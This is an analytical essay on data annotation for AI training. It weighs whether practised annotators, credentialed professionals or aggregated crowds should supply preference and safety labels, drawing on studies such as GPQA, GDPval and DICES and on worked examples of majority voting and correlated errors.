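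Pidoux and colleagues argue that this work demands adaptability and resilience, two competences that employers don't recognise. Moderators cope with unclear instructions, changing schedules and disturbing material. Employers treat this ability as a natural trait, much as they have often treated the skills in women's work, and so don't pay for it. The comparison is reasonable, but the survey covered working conditions and did not measure either competence. Long hours may show only that people needed the job. Pidoux and colleagues also don't show that more resilient moderators make better decisions. Their figures are good evidence that these workers deserve better conditions, but much weaker evidence that they are experts.

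The word "expert" in these arguments can mean that annotators know the dataset, that practice has made them good at labelling, or that they know the subject from their own lives. An annotator may fit only one of these descriptions.

### Knowing the dataset

Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, found some signs that workers knew things requesters did not. They studied 210 sets of task instructions and interviewed 55 workers, managers and requesters. Their fieldwork covered three platforms operating in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Buenos Aires. Some workers showed them guides that colleagues had written to help one another understand the tasks and answer them efficiently. Presumably the official instructions left something out. Such guides may explain the data, or only how to get an answer accepted.

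Miceli and Posada also suggest that such knowledge rarely reaches the requester because workers who depend on the income come to obey the instructions, even when the instructions impose the requester's view of the world. In the African survey, 52 of the 63 people who answered a question about problems at work feared reprisals for speaking up, and 42 mentioned strict confidentiality agreements.

Requesters can also fail to ask annotators for explanations. In the Setswana project, by far the most common dispute was over whether a tweet was negative or neutral. Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute this to indirect and ironic political comment, which makes it hard to tell a statement of fact from a criticism. The annotators were native speakers and might have explained many of these cases, but the project did not use the labelling software's comment box.

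How well annotators know a dataset depends on how much of it they see. Each Setswana annotator read practically all of their dataset. NVIDIA divided HelpSteer3 among so many people that each judged about 20 to 30 comparisons on average, less than 0.1% of the dataset. The requester can examine all the labels at once and is more likely to notice a pattern, such as a missing group. An annotator may still know better why a particular item was hard to judge. The claim that annotators know the dataset best is plausible for small, stable teams but doubtful for large crowds.

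### Skill from practice

If labelling is a skill, people should get better at it with practice. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, tested this with 25 people who looked for techniques of social influence, such as manipulation, in invented dialogues aimed at teenagers. Ten were psychologists or communication specialists, and the rest were teachers, parents and adolescents. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again from scratch.

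The second time, the annotators were about 11 per cent faster and usually wrote more detailed descriptions. Their agreement on which techniques were present hardly changed, rising from 0.319 to 0.327 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The specialists gained most, going from an average of 2.28 possible consequences listed per dialogue to 3.27, while the other groups went from 2.45 to 2.51. Practice may therefore add most to the work of people who already know the subject. Markiewicz and colleagues had no gold labels, so they couldn't tell whether the additional observations were correct. Some of the gain in speed may have come from seeing the same dialogues twice.

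The Setswana annotators, three students, seem to have got worse as they gained experience. They labelled seven batches of about 500 tweets, and their chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. The tweets don't appear to have become harder. Abdulmumin and colleagues found that agreement was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within the same minute, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. The later batches took longer and coincided with tests and deadlines at the students' university. Students who worked at the same time may also have talked to each other, which would raise agreement without making the labels better.

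Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) give the strongest example of skill without a credential in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They hired freelancers to read articles and decide whether a person or an AI system had written each one. Half of each batch of 60 came from publications such as the New York Times, and half from a language model given the same headlines. Four of the first five annotators, who seldom or never used chatbots for writing, identified 57 per cent of the AI articles but also labelled about 52 per cent of the human ones as AI, which is close to guessing. The fifth edited AI-written text every day and was almost perfect. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with backgrounds similar to the fifth annotator's, and all did well on the same batch.

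These five frequent users then judged four more batches. The later articles came from other models or had been paraphrased, and for the final batch the researchers told the model to avoid the clues the annotators said they looked for. The majority vote of the five was wrong about one article in 300. Only one of the automatic detectors in the comparison did as well. The annotators had received no training and no feedback on their mistakes.

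Individually, the annotators were less dependable, with error rates of 4 to 21 per cent across the 300 articles. One of them took slang and contractions as signs of a human writer, and missed all 30 AI articles in the final batch. The vote worked because the annotators relied on different clues. One noticed that the models kept naming people Emily or Sarah, while another looked for quotations that didn't sound like speech. The models date from 2024, and these annotators might do worse against current ones.

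The experiment shows that people can have a rare and useful skill that no degree certifies, and that a requester can find them with a short test on the task itself. These people had learned the skill by editing and writing with chatbots, so the experiment doesn't show that annotation creates it. Collins and Evans would recognise them as experts without certificates. Russell and colleagues credited all five by name in the paper and linked to their profiles so that others could hire them.

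### Knowledge from life

Some annotators know the subject because they live with it. *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019) compared two pairs of annotators on 1,851 tweets with pictures. The tweets came from young people in Chicago linked to a teenage gang member who died in 2014. A local violence prevention organisation chose the first pair, two Black Chicagoans in their twenties who knew the area, its slang and its gangs. The second pair were master's students in social work with about two weeks of training, including a week observing some of the young people's accounts. All four marked whether each tweet showed aggression, loss or substance use.

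The two groups largely agreed about loss and substance use but differed over aggression. The two students marked 2.9 and 4.8 per cent of tweets as aggressive, while the two community members marked 13.4 and 20.3 per cent. Both students marked the same tweet as aggressive in about 1 per cent of cases, and both community members did so in about 10 per cent. When a student and a community member disagreed about aggression, the community member was nearly always the one who saw it.

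Much of this disagreement involved hand gestures. In interviews, the community members explained that making a gang's sign upwards shows loyalty to the gang, while making it downwards insults it. The students were no more likely to mark a tweet as aggressive when it showed a gesture. The community members also recognised a handmade card as one that came from a prison, and a drawing of several faces as a memorial to local rappers who had been killed. Patton and colleagues point out that hiring more students would probably not have revealed what the gestures meant, because the students would have kept agreeing that they meant nothing.

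This is good evidence that lived knowledge changes labels, but weaker evidence that it makes them more accurate, because there was no gold label for aggression. The researchers gave the community members no definition of aggression, to learn how those annotators understood the term, so some of the gap may reflect a lower threshold for calling something aggressive. Patton and colleagues suggest that the community members may have labelled tweets as aggressive when in doubt, since missing a threat could lead to the death of someone they knew. The students may have been more reluctant to use the label, to avoid stereotyping Black teenagers. The community members also disagreed with each other on 13.4 per cent of tweets, often about gestures, and admitted they had sometimes picked the wrong label by accident.

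The purpose of the labels affects which mistakes matter most. An outreach team that wants to prevent a shooting may accept many false alarms. If police use the same labels, a false alarm could help put an innocent teenager under suspicion. Community members can explain what a gesture means, but knowing that isn't enough to decide how many false alarms are acceptable.

### Whether a medical answer is right

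The main objection is that someone can know a dataset thoroughly without knowing whether the answers in it are true. Suppose an annotator has compared 2,000 answers about medicines. She knows how each model words its warnings, and she has noticed that answers about elderly patients tend to be short. If both answers in a pair recommend a dose that would damage the kidneys, she may miss it, and so may all her colleagues. People's skill at detecting AI text doesn't answer this objection, because Russell and colleagues did not examine whether the articles were factually accurate.

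People who regard annotators as experts can reply that they never claimed otherwise. Rothschild and colleagues want annotators to help explain what a dataset contains and where it is weak, and that work doesn't require a medical degree. Many preference labels have nothing to do with medicine. The gains among Markiewicz's specialists suggest that doctors who are new to annotation also have something to learn. Experienced annotators could also tell the requester which answers need a doctor's attention.

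This reply is persuasive, but it narrows the claim. These annotators are experts in the dataset or the community it came from, and calling them "domain experts" without saying so invites people to trust them on medicine as well. The suggestion that they could pass difficult answers to a doctor also assumes that they can tell which answers are difficult. The four annotators who did little better than chance at spotting AI text rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5, not far below the 4.39 of the five who were good at it. Before relying on annotators to decide which answers a doctor should see, a requester would need to test them on answers that a doctor had already checked.

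## The view that credentialed professionals should supply the labels

Many AI developers, and the data firms that recruit for them, would have doctors compare medical answers from the start, so that they catch errors such as a dangerous dose. They argue that as models improve, only people trained in the field can see the mistakes that remain. Early chatbots often contradicted themselves or ignored the question, which any attentive reader could notice. A newer model may draft a fluent contract with one clause that no court would enforce. An annotator without legal training sees two good contracts and picks the one that reads better. The reward model then learns to favour readable contracts, whether or not they are enforceable.

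Hiring more annotators doesn't fix labelling errors if they all lack the same knowledge. Label Studio's *What is expert annotation?*, a page from a company that sells labelling software, describes a hypothetical case in which crowd labels are "consistently wrong in ways only a domain insider would notice", and nobody notices until a junior doctor or paralegal sees the finished model's output. The example is part of a sales pitch and has no data behind it, but the mechanism is plausible.

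Developers also want experts for work that a computer can't check. 凤凰网 explains that models became good at programming because software can test automatically whether code runs, so the models could learn by trial and error. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies have therefore paid billions of dollars for professionals to write rubrics for work in their fields. A developer can apply one rubric to many answers, so a professional's knowledge, and any mistakes, affect far more answers than they would through a single label.

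### Questions that a web search can't answer

The classic evidence for this view is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues released in 2023. Specialists wrote the questions so that searching the web would help little. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the results. People who had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field answered 65 per cent correctly, or 74 per cent after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. Highly skilled people from other fields answered only 34 per cent correctly, despite free use of the web and an average of more than 30 minutes per question. Each question had four options, so guessing would give 25 per cent.

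A rough calculation turns these scores into something closer to preference labels. Suppose that each person either knows the answer or guesses at random, and let k be the share of questions they know:

accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 4

Accuracy of 34 per cent then means that the outsiders knew 12 per cent of the answers, while the specialists knew 53 per cent. If they had to choose between one right answer and one wrong one, both groups would guess correctly half the time when they didn't know, so the outsiders would be right about 56 per cent of the time and the specialists about 77 per cent. A requester would need the majority vote of about 37 outsiders to match one specialist, even if the outsiders made their mistakes independently. At the $16 an hour that Google's generalist raters reported as starting pay, 37 people would cost $592 an hour, more than the highest hourly rate recruiters advertise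 for a lawyer.

The calculation favours specialists more than ordinary labelling would, because Rein and colleagues set out to write questions that outsiders would fail, whereas a careful reader can check many of the answers chatbots give to users. The calculation also assumes that someone who doesn't know the answer learns nothing from reading two attempts at it, though spotting a flaw in an argument can be easier than finding the answer.

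Developers now mostly use a subset called GPQA Diamond, which contains 198 questions that both specialist checkers answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. Because the questions were selected for that gap, Diamond can't show how large the gap usually is. It has been more useful for tracking models' progress. GPT-4 scored 39 per cent when the questions came out. In 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model had outscored PhD holders on them, and by the end of 2025 the leading models answered about nine in ten correctly.

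When a model outscores specialists, a layperson has very little chance of finding its remaining mistakes, which strengthens the case for hiring specialists. But a specialist who would have got a question wrong may also miss the model's mistake on it. GPQA is good evidence that specialists can judge hard scientific answers better than outsiders can, but much weaker evidence that their judgement should be final.

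### How developers choose their experts

In GPQA the experts' qualifications closely matched the questions. The match is less clear in commercial work, where requesters have to decide what counts as expertise in fields such as property management or retail. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for a test of professional work in 44 occupations. Each expert needed at least four years in the occupation, and they averaged 14. Their CVs had to show professional recognition, promotion and management responsibilities. They then had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz.

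These experts wrote tasks based on their own jobs, and other experts reviewed each task at least three times. The 220 tasks that OpenAI published would each take a professional nearly seven hours on average. Graders from the same occupation then compared work by models and by people, without being told which was which, and explained each choice. Grading a task for the first time took them almost two hours on average, which is far more care than a preference label usually gets.

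The graders agreed with one another 71 per cent of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.42, assuming each piece of work was equally likely to win and there were no ties. An AI judge that OpenAI trained to imitate them agreed with them 66 per cent of the time. When other experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred GPT-5's work in 23 per cent of their ratings. Some of this disagreement is probably legitimate, because the graders also considered style, layout and relevance. Even so, a requester who pays for one such expert gets a single professional opinion that a second expert may well reverse.

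The graders' reasons also suggest that they didn't always need their professional knowledge. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and black squares appeared in more than half of the PDF files it produced. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they didn't follow the instructions. A layperson could have noticed many of these faults. Professional training matters more for catching dangerous mistakes. Experts rated about 3 per cent of GPT-5's losing answers as catastrophic, a category that included wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. Patwardhan and colleagues had no lay graders, so they can't say how many faults only an expert would have caught.

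The experts also had a stake in the comparison, since they were judging a machine's work against work from their own occupation. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names but warn that graders may still have recognised them, for instance by the OpenAI models' frequent use of dashes. A professional who resents the competition could mark a model down. The results don't suggest that such bias was overwhelming, because the graders rated the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as equal to or better than the human in 47.6 per cent of comparisons.

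Other requesters rely more on the data firms. For *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), vendors vetted the experts through skill tests, interviews by a recruiter or an AI system, and a review of past employers and seniority. *Xpertbench* (2026) describes a platform on which ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has gathered about 3,000 experts. The paper presents them as having either degrees from leading Chinese universities or two to ten years of practice. Experts with only two years of practice would not have qualified for GDPval. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 academic publications on machine learning that mention experts. They found that many never define the term and that researchers rarely looked for knowledge outside formal education and professional certification.

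Published accounts often dwell on where the experts used to work. *APEX-Agents* (2026), which drew 256 experts from Mercor, names McKinsey, Morgan Stanley and Disney among their former employers. For 96 tasks, a fifth of the total, the researchers also had experts who had not worked on the task carry it out from scratch. They found a minor problem in 10 per cent of those tasks and fixed similar problems in the others. A buyer can learn more about the quality of the data from that check than from the employers' names.

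### Scarce judgement and its price

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, turn the developers' argument into an economic model. It concerns benchmarks, the standard tests by which developers compare models. An item on a benchmark is useful if it separates better models from worse ones, and they write its usefulness d as

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the item's difficulty and c is the ability of the best models. The function φ is highest when the two are equal, because an item that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, doesn't distinguish between them. The last term, z, measures how far the item has leaked into training data or developers have tuned their models to it. As c rises, easy items stop being useful and somebody has to write harder ones. By the same reasoning, a preference label adds little when the reward model could already have predicted it.

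Esposito and Zhang argue that very few people can write the harder items. In their view, ten thousand evaluators with less expertise can't replace a hundred highly expert ones, because the larger group would mostly write questions that current models already answer. Their equations don't prove this, since they are built on the assumptions that better evaluators can write harder items and that the cost rises ever more steeply with difficulty. They also don't think a credential is enough. They want evaluators who know their field, understand how AI systems fail and can design a fair test, but many distinguished professionals don't meet all three requirements.

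They cite pay data from micro1, a company that supplies professionals for AI training, as evidence of scarcity. The data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance, who earned on average about 15 to 25 per cent more per hour than in their main jobs. The premium was 35 to 50 per cent for those with the hardest tasks and scarcest credentials, and close to zero for routine tasks. A lawyer who normally earns $100 an hour might get $150 for interpreting an unclear statute and about $100 for routine checking.

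micro1 sells expert labour and benefits from the belief that it is scarce, so its own platform data need caution. Hourly rates also leave out the unpaid gaps between projects, which can be long. One result still bears on whether buyers want more than an impressive CV. When Esposito and Zhang compared people in the same field with similar credentials and experience, the hardest quarter of tasks carried a premium about 28 percentage points higher than the easiest quarter. Buyers who cared only about the credential would have had little reason to pay that difference. But a price can't show that the labels were accurate, only that someone thought they were worth buying.

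### Credentials as a selling point

Some sociologists call the labels sold in this market "premium labels", because data firms charge more for annotators' degrees, specialist knowledge and prestige. The firms present an annotator's training as quality assurance. Joe Kim, chief executive of the expert network Office Hours, makes this case in Sacra's *Joe Kim, CEO of Office Hours, on the end of crowdwork*. He sees "more and more demand for quality assurances around expert quality and credentialing", and contrasts this with an older labelling industry that depends on crowds.

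Professionals who take the work often distinguish themselves from ordinary annotators. Some describe it as consulting, service or moonlighting, which lets them dissociate themselves from "data work", though others call it exploitation. Some fear that they are helping technology companies undermine their fields, while others hope to influence AI from the inside. Good pay, prestige and a view of unreleased technology attract both groups. Abbott's account of competing occupations helps explain why they distinguish themselves. If a lawyer and a crowdworker are both choosing the better of two answers, the lawyer has an interest in describing the task as legal work.

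Robert Wolfe and Aayushi Dangol studied how the firms use this language, according to Rutgers, where Wolfe teaches. They read posts on X by five data firms and their chief executives, and transcripts of 29 podcasts on which the executives appeared between June and December 2025. They analysed how the executives spoke about the expertise of AI systems, people and institutions. Dangol concluded that the expert work the firms envision looks precarious and resembles the gig work that lower-paid people already do. Wolfe asks what would happen to a society in which expertise became cheap and "divorced from the expert". Executives on podcasts are usually promoting something, so the study is better evidence of what the firms want investors and recruits to believe than of how they produce labels.

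Working conditions give some support to Dangol's conclusion. *Human Labor Behind AI* analysed 223 job postings on Mercor in December 2025 and found average pay of $74 an hour, along with opaque management, uneven access to tasks and regional gaps in pay. A screenwriter quoted by Longreads called the work "the gig economy to the very extreme". According to Bianet, the workers include laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. A data firm can therefore advertise a former banker's career while giving him a contract that may end at short notice, so that in Freidson's terms he has a professional's prestige without control over the work.

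In *Expertise as Proxy*, Pota questions what the title of expert means on annotation platforms. He interviewed "expert" annotators from several fields who worked through companies such as Surge AI and Outlier. Developers and platforms define experts as people with a master's degree or a PhD in a relevant subject. Pota found that the platforms granted the title opaquely and revoked it arbitrarily, which is professionalism on an employer's terms under Evetts's distinction.

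Pota also argues that training on human feedback works best when reviewers converge on one answer. Science and engineering questions usually have one, but historians and literary critics often make progress by disagreeing. Requiring convergence reduces their expertise to remembering facts. For example, two historians may give well-argued but incompatible reasons for the fall of the Roman Republic. If the requester keeps only the labels on which they agree, it will keep facts such as dates and lose the arguments. In creative fields, Pota thinks the platforms reduce creativity to credentials.

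Annotators' judgement can go unrecognised even when nobody disputes their credentials. For *Human In/Off the Loop*, a researcher spent 20 weeks interviewing and shadowing workers at a data annotation company in China and an AI start-up in the United States. The same item went through several rounds of labelling, cross-checking and calibration until people settled on a "standard" judgement. The companies then treated that judgement as impersonal data and gave nobody credit for the interpretation behind it. A requester who handles expert labels this way discards much of the individual judgement they paid for.

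### Whether credentials do more than reassure buyers

Pota concludes that expertise serves as "a brittle legitimizing category" for the labels that developers treat as true, and does little to improve the models. On this view, a developer facing an uncertain question hires someone with a PhD so that the chosen answer looks authoritative. Kohli (2026), in *Why AI Companies Are Hiring More PhD-Level Annotators*, a page from the recruitment company Careerflow, replies that the trend is not "driven by prestige". He says that judging specialist work takes people with specialist judgement. Yet he lists "professional credibility in regulated industries" as a benefit, which is very close to what Pota means by legitimacy.

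The developers' better reply is that credentials reduce the number of people a requester must test to find good annotators. If half of all cardiologists could reliably judge answers about heart drugs, compared with one in a hundred people on an open platform, finding 50 good annotators would mean testing about 100 cardiologists or 5,000 crowdworkers. The credential would be worth using even though half the people who held it were unsuitable. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning holds whenever a qualification is much more common among competent people than among everyone else.

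When Russell and colleagues looked for people who could recognise AI-written text, they could ignore degrees and test everyone because they knew which articles a machine had written. To test people on heart drugs, a requester first needs questions with correct answers, and usually has to get them from a cardiologist, so even an open competition would depend on credentials at the start.

This reply defends credentials only as a first filter. Careerflow's *How to Recruit Human Experts for Specialized AI Tasks* acknowledges that knowledge of a field "alone is not sufficient" for annotation, and recommends a paid trial on typical tasks. OpenAI's quiz for GDPval served a similar purpose. A requester that skips such a test knows an annotator has a degree, but can only hope they have the skill to annotate.

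Pota did not compare models trained on different labels, so his interviews can't show that expert labels fail to improve models. Developers can make that comparison privately, and they keep buying expert labels, which suggests they see some benefit, though they may also value being able to tell customers that doctors checked the answers. His argument is strongest for interpretive questions in the humanities, although even there a historian is more likely than a layperson to notice an invented quotation. It is weak for questions like those in GPQA, where specialists clearly knew more. His finding about titles matters in every field. A university awards a degree under published rules, so the degree remains some evidence of knowledge, but a buyer can infer very little from a title that a platform grants and withdraws without explanation.

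The case for experts does not require them to label everything. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), researchers had several language models label the same material and asked experts about the cases where the models disagreed. The models used the experts' comments to revise the codebook, the written rules for labelling, and the revised version worked better than one that experts had developed by hand. This method uses expensive expert judgement where it is most likely to change a label. But if every model labels the same dangerous dose as safe, the case is never sent to a doctor.

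## The view that an annotator's expert standing is beside the point

Some writers doubt that anyone's expertise should decide a label. If they are right, the choice between doctors and practised crowdworkers doesn't matter. One argument is that a requester who collects enough independent opinions, and combines them well, doesn't need an expert. Another is that many labels record a choice about how an AI system should behave, and that nobody is an expert on such choices and many people are entitled to a say in them.

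Both arguments depend on what an annotator is for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible roles. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time to consider. They may give evidence about something the designers don't know, which can be a fact about the world or a fact about what a community thinks. Or they may hold authority, so that the company has reason to follow their decision because of whom they represent, even when it thinks they are wrong. Each role calls for a different way of collecting labels:

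| Role | Whom to hire | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People likely to judge as the designers would | Comparison with the designers' own labels; agreement | Usually a single verdict, treating disagreement as noise |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Agreement, as a sign that annotators are tracking the same fact | Usually a single verdict |
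| Evidence about community opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views well | Neither agreement nor gold labels | The share of people holding each view |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Neither agreement nor gold labels | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as the usual starting point |

Recognition as an expert in a subject matters fully only when annotators give evidence about a fact. In the other roles, a doctor's medical degree gives her label no extra weight unless the requester has another reason to want it.

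### Extending the designers' judgement

Coyne's clearest example of extension is InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI described in 2022. The researchers wrote that they were aligning it "to our preferences". They answered annotators' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room and tended to reject candidates who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. NVIDIA's rule about the novelist and the makeshift bomb works the same way, because an annotator who thinks the request is harmless must still flag it.

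Predicting what the designers would say takes labelling skill, and a requester may reasonably pay more for it. But designers have no reason to defer to an annotator who disagrees with them. A toxicologist who thinks the company's policy on household chemicals is too strict still has to apply it.

Coyne allows an important exception when the designers simply want the truth, because the best way to carry out their wishes is then to hire people who can find it. A company that wants correct drug doses, and has no view about what they are, should recruit annotators as it would if it were using their labels as evidence. Much specialist labelling probably works like this. The requester decides on the format and the safety policy, and expects the lawyer to know the law. Extension therefore makes expertise irrelevant only where the designers already know which answer they want.

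Requesters often leave annotators' role unclear. OpenAI told its annotators to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without saying whether to go by company policy, public opinion or their own views. Coyne suspects that instructions like this partly explain why annotators often disagree. He also warns against advertising one role while using another. If a company announces that doctors judged its medical answers but discards their labels whenever they conflict with its policy, the doctors appear responsible for harmful answers even though the company kept control.

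### When a majority can replace an expert

Even for questions of fact, a requester may be able to manage without experts. The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic argument for this in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that the argument assumes every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and that voters' mistakes are independent. Under those conditions, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100 per cent as voters join.

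Suppose each annotator labels 70 per cent of answers correctly. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

Three annotators are therefore right 78.4 per cent of the time. Five reach 83.7 per cent and seven reach 87.4 per cent, so seven do better than one expert who is right 85 per cent of the time. At $16 an hour each, seven people cost $112 an hour, less than some credentialed experts charge.

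Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) gave this argument its best-known early support in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to repeat five language tasks that experts had already done, and collected ten labels for each item. In one task, which cost $2 for 7,000 ratings, people rated how much anger, fear, joy and other emotions a headline expressed. On average, the combined ratings of four non-experts agreed with the other experts as well as a single expert's ratings did. For fear, even ten non-experts fell slightly short.

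In another task, workers decided which meaning of "president" a passage used. Their majority vote differed from the gold label in one of 177 cases, and in that case the gold label was wrong. An expert had labeled the Egyptian president as the head of a company, and the workers had voted nine to one against that label.

These results are good evidence that a crowd can match experts on tasks that any fluent reader can do, but not that a crowd could check a drug dose. Snow and colleagues chose tasks that non-experts could learn easily, and most of the knowledge the workers used came from speaking English.

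They also improved on simple voting by giving more weight to reliable workers. In the simplest version of the method, an annotator with accuracy a gets a vote of weight

w = log(a / (1 − a))

Someone who guesses between two options is right half the time and gets a weight of zero. An annotator who is right 85 per cent of the time gets a weight of about 1.73, and one who is right 70 per cent of the time gets 0.85. The more accurate annotator narrowly outvotes two of the less accurate ones but loses to three. Using a fuller version of this rule, Snow and colleagues raised accuracy by an average of 4 percentage points when workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, and by 3.4 points when they judged which of two events came first.

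Weighted voting is perhaps the best argument for ignoring professional titles, because a crowdworker and a professor with the same record get the same weight. But it can still depend on expertise, as Snow and colleagues needed some expert labels to measure each worker's accuracy. The weights also make little difference if everyone is about equally reliable. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025) identifies conditions under which a simple majority is the best rule for binary labels, starting from annotators who all have the same pattern of errors.

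### When annotators share their mistakes

The weak point in Condorcet's argument is its assumption that voters judge independently. Annotators who never meet can still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that voters who don't influence one another are still affected by common causes, such as the same misleading evidence, the same concepts or the same noisy room. When one is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

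Suppose the annotators are right 82.5 per cent of the time on four fifths of the answers, but only 20 per cent of the time on the remaining fifth. That fifth might be answers that recommend a dangerous dose in a calm, professional tone. Average accuracy is still 70 per cent:

0.8 × 0.825 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.66 + 0.04 = 0.70

Within each group of answers the annotators err independently, but the majority now does much worse:

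| Number of annotators | Accuracy if all mistakes are independent | Accuracy with the shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 75.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 77.9% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 79.0% |
| Very many | Approaches 100% | Levels off at 80% |

Adding annotators makes a majority vote more accurate on the easier answers but less accurate on the hard ones. A single annotator gets 20 per cent of the hard answers right, while a majority vote of seven gets about 3 per cent right. No number of these annotators can match the expert who is right 85 per cent of the time.

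Agreement rates wouldn't reveal the problem either, since two of these annotators give the same label to about 71 per cent of the easier answers and 68 per cent of the hard ones.

*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result. With a very large number of voters, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, which is one fifth in this example. The same work gives a formula for how many independent voters a group is worth, judged by how steady its share of correct votes is:

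effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

Here n is the number of voters and γ is the correlation between their chances of being right. In the example, γ is about 0.30, so seven annotators are equivalent to about 2.5 independent ones, and no group, however large, is equivalent to more than about 3.4.

There is some evidence on how often human annotators share errors in this way. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and hid those instructions from the crowdworkers who checked the answers. Compared with the researchers' own checks of 300 answers, the crowdworkers missed factual errors, and they missed more of them when the answer sounded confident. Inattention doesn't seem to explain this, because when the researchers slipped in answers to the wrong question in an earlier round, annotators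 rated these lower more than 97 per cent of the time. The researchers acknowledge that their own checks weren't strictly unbiased, and the models are now old. Still, a confident tone could mislead a whole pool of careful annotators at once.

Replacing people with AI judges doesn't remove the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of multiple-choice questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but when models failed, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. *JABER* (2026) lists biases that AI judges may share, such as favouring longer answers or the first answer they see, and adds that judges from the same model family are likely to make more similar errors.

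Good procedure can therefore replace expertise where ordinary annotators are usually right and make different mistakes from one another. Where they all lack the same knowledge, the requester needs someone who has it, with or without a credential. The master's students who labelled tweets from Chicago lacked knowledge of gang signs, which two local residents supplied. For a question about a drug dose, the person with the knowledge will usually be a pharmacist or a doctor.

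### Questions on which nobody is an expert

Condorcet's theorem applies only where an answer can be correct or incorrect. If a requester asks whether a chatbot should joke about religion, there may be no correct answer for the majority to reach. Coyne thinks the right way to handle such a question depends on what would settle it.

Some questions are about a community's standards. Whether it is offensive to repeat the swear words in a popular song depends on what people find offensive, so the requester should ask a representative sample and record how opinion divides. If 60 per cent object, that percentage is the result to report, because a majority vote would show only that most people object. Checking whether a second sample gives a similar split would be a better test of these labels than agreement between annotators, who should disagree when the public does.

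On other questions, reasonable people keep disagreeing and no standard decides between them. Coyne thinks either the designers' preferences or the public's authority may settle these questions. He favours the designers on tone, since the product is theirs, and the public on political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. He accepts that there is a fact about who won, but thinks the decision to refuse raises questions of democratic legitimacy.

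Coyne argues that annotators have this authority only if they are a random or representative group, like a small legislature, and the company agrees to let them decide. He gives the example of "jury learning", a 2022 method by Mitchell Gordon and colleagues. It predicts how each annotator would label a comment, and the person using it chooses which groups make up the jury and in what proportions. A doctor on such a jury would have one vote, like everyone else.

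Coyne considers the objection that annotators can't have real authority over a company that hires them and writes their questions. He replies that governments set up independent agencies to supervise the government itself. This shows that such an arrangement is possible, but the law usually protects an agency, while a company can usually stop consulting its annotators whenever it likes. Few current annotators have authority in Coyne's sense. He says that the consent he requires is seldom explicit, and pools such as NVIDIA's don't represent the people who use the systems.

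### One dataset, three verdicts

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) give an unusually good view of how safety experts and the public differ. They took 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe, and asked 123 people in the United States, of various ages and ethnic groups, to judge the chatbot's last reply in each. They then dropped 19 people for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. A companion set has 990 conversations, each judged by 60 to 70 annotators from a pool of 173 in India and the United States.

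The company's safety specialists also labelled the 350 conversations. One specialist labelled each conversation, and a group of five verified the label. The specialists' label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34 per cent of conversations. In 30 per cent, the specialists chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe", and in 4 per cent the reverse was true.

The meaning of this gap depends on the annotators' role. If their role was to extend the designers' judgement, the crowd got a third of the conversations wrong, because these specialists write the rules that annotators follow. If they were giving evidence about harm, the specialists may have recognised dangers that most people miss or may have become too ready to see danger, and somebody would have to check which. If the annotators had authority, the specialists were a handful of people with an unusual point of view. The 34 per cent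 figure fits all three readings, so it can't show that the specialists' labels were better.

### Disagreement as information

Most requesters would reduce the 104 remaining opinions on each DICES conversation to one label. Many researchers object to this. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers and concluded that the field wrongly treats disagreement as noise, when much of it reflects real differences in how people see the material. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that when several readings of an answer are valid, the method of combining labels determines which of them the model learns about. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) likewise describes disagreement among psychiatrists as a difference over norms.

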